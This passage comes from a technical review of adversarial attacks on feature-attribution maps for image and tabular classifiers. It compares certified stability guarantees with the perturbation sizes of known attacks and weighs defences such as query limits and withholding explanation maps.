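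Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, show how little this certifies. If the smoothing keeps each feature with a probability of 25%, the guarantee covers at most two added features, out of 196 patches in their images, and the model loses accuracy. They instead estimate how often the prediction survives when random features are added. To know this rate to within $\varepsilon$, with a chance of error of at most $p$, one needs

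$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/p)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. For $\varepsilon=p=0.1$, that is 150 runs of the model, whatever the size of the image.

Neither guarantee limits the attacks in the previous sections, because both guarantees keep the image fixed and vary the selection of features. If a dog's head and its body are each enough for the label "dog", a map of either can be stable. An attacker could then move the map from one to the other, and both maps would pass the stability test.

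### Certified sizes and actual attacks

The next table compares the pixel certificates with earlier attacks on a 224 by 224 colour image, assuming values from 0 to 1.

| Perturbation | Euclidean length |
|---|---|
| Largest covered by the pixel certificates | 0.10 to 0.22 |
| One faint disc with a radius of 20 pixels that shifts each value by 8 steps | 1.9 |
| eXIAA at a weight of 0.06 with 10% of values selected, if the two photographs typically differ by 30% of the range | about 2 |
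| Sign noise of 8 steps | 12.2 |
| AttaXAI after 50,000 queries, on the likelier reading of its results | about 15 |

The longest perturbations the certificates cover are therefore 55 to 120 times shorter than sign noise. A perturbation of length 0.10 can change only about three pixels by 8 steps each.

These certificates depend on a perturbation's overall size, not its pattern. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies only balls, in which all directions count equally. A coloured circle is covered if the total change to the pixel values is small enough, but even a faint circle usually exceeds the limit because it changes thousands of values at once. The overview also describes smoothing that certifies regions of other shapes, which might suit circles better. None of these guarantees covers replaced words,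 because they apply only to changes in pixels.

Stronger smoothing can't extend the guarantee to perturbations of length 12.2 in photographs without destroying the picture. At the 75% threshold, it would take noise with a standard deviation of 18 times the brightness range. Averaging over a ball has the same problem, since the noise in each value has to be about as large as the whole perturbation.

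Proven limits are more promising for tables with few columns. In a record with 40 columns scaled from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.10 can shift every column by 0.016 at once. But switching a single binary feature, such as whether an app has a certain permission, is a change of length 1, ten times that.

### Does a stable map carry less information?

A method that returned the same map for every image would receive a perfect certificate. When Anani and colleagues computed gradient and guided backpropagation maps at the last spatial layer of ResNet-18, the maps had the highest share of certified pixels but were nearly constant grid patterns. In tests that tiled four images of different classes together, the maps were no better than chance at locating the correct one. Kiourti and colleagues had found something similar for SmoothGrad.

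Explanation maps can be both stable and informative, at least for the 100 confidently classified images in these tests. At the input layer, layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE had the most certified pixels of the twelve methods. With $K=10$, their certified pixels lay almost entirely in the correct image. Deleting those pixels also lowered the network's confidence fastest.

Each measure can mislead on its own, however, so a method's certificate means little unless the method does well on all three. The plain gradient map did best at finding the right image at the input layer with a certified length of 0.10, but almost none of its pixels were certified. Deleting pixels also lowered confidence steeply for the uninformative grid patterns, perhaps because the holes disturbed the network.

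For integrated gradients, Wang and Kong found no loss from smoothing. In a similar test with tiled images, the score was 0.402 without smoothing and 0.409 with it. Their example maps use a ball of radius about 0.35, which changes a typical colour value by only 0.2 on the 0 to 255 scale. If the test used the same radius, the result doesn't show what much stronger smoothing would do.

### Limiting queries and withholding maps

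The proofs don't cover attacks of the usual size, so the model's owner may prefer to restrict what an attacker can learn. A limit on queries works best against pixel-by-pixel searches on large images. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the theory section's formula gives an alignment of only 0.08 with the best direction after 1,000 queries, compared with 0.85 after 100 queries for a record with 40 columns. The limit also does little against eXIAA, which needs two queries per image once the attacker has scored a pool of pictures, and an attacker with several accounts gets several times the allowance.

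Without maps, AttaXAI cannot measure the distance it tries to reduce. The attacker can rebuild a LIME map from scores, but only with many more queries, so the two restrictions work better together. The results of Milli and colleagues imply that withholding gradient maps also makes the model harder to copy for a transfer attack. But if the outsider is the person who needs the explanation, withholding it defeats its purpose. The owner could then return a coarse map, which hides the signed gradients but still allows a slower search.

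| Attacker's access | Effect of limiting queries | Effect of withholding maps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | None | None |
| Returned scores and maps | Large for pixel searches on photographs, small for eXIAA and short records | Large for gradient maps, smaller for LIME |
| Returned scores only | Makes rebuilding maps slower | None, since the attacker receives no maps |
| A substitute model or plain noise | None, unless the attacker still has to copy the target or check labels | None, unless the attacker still has to copy the target |
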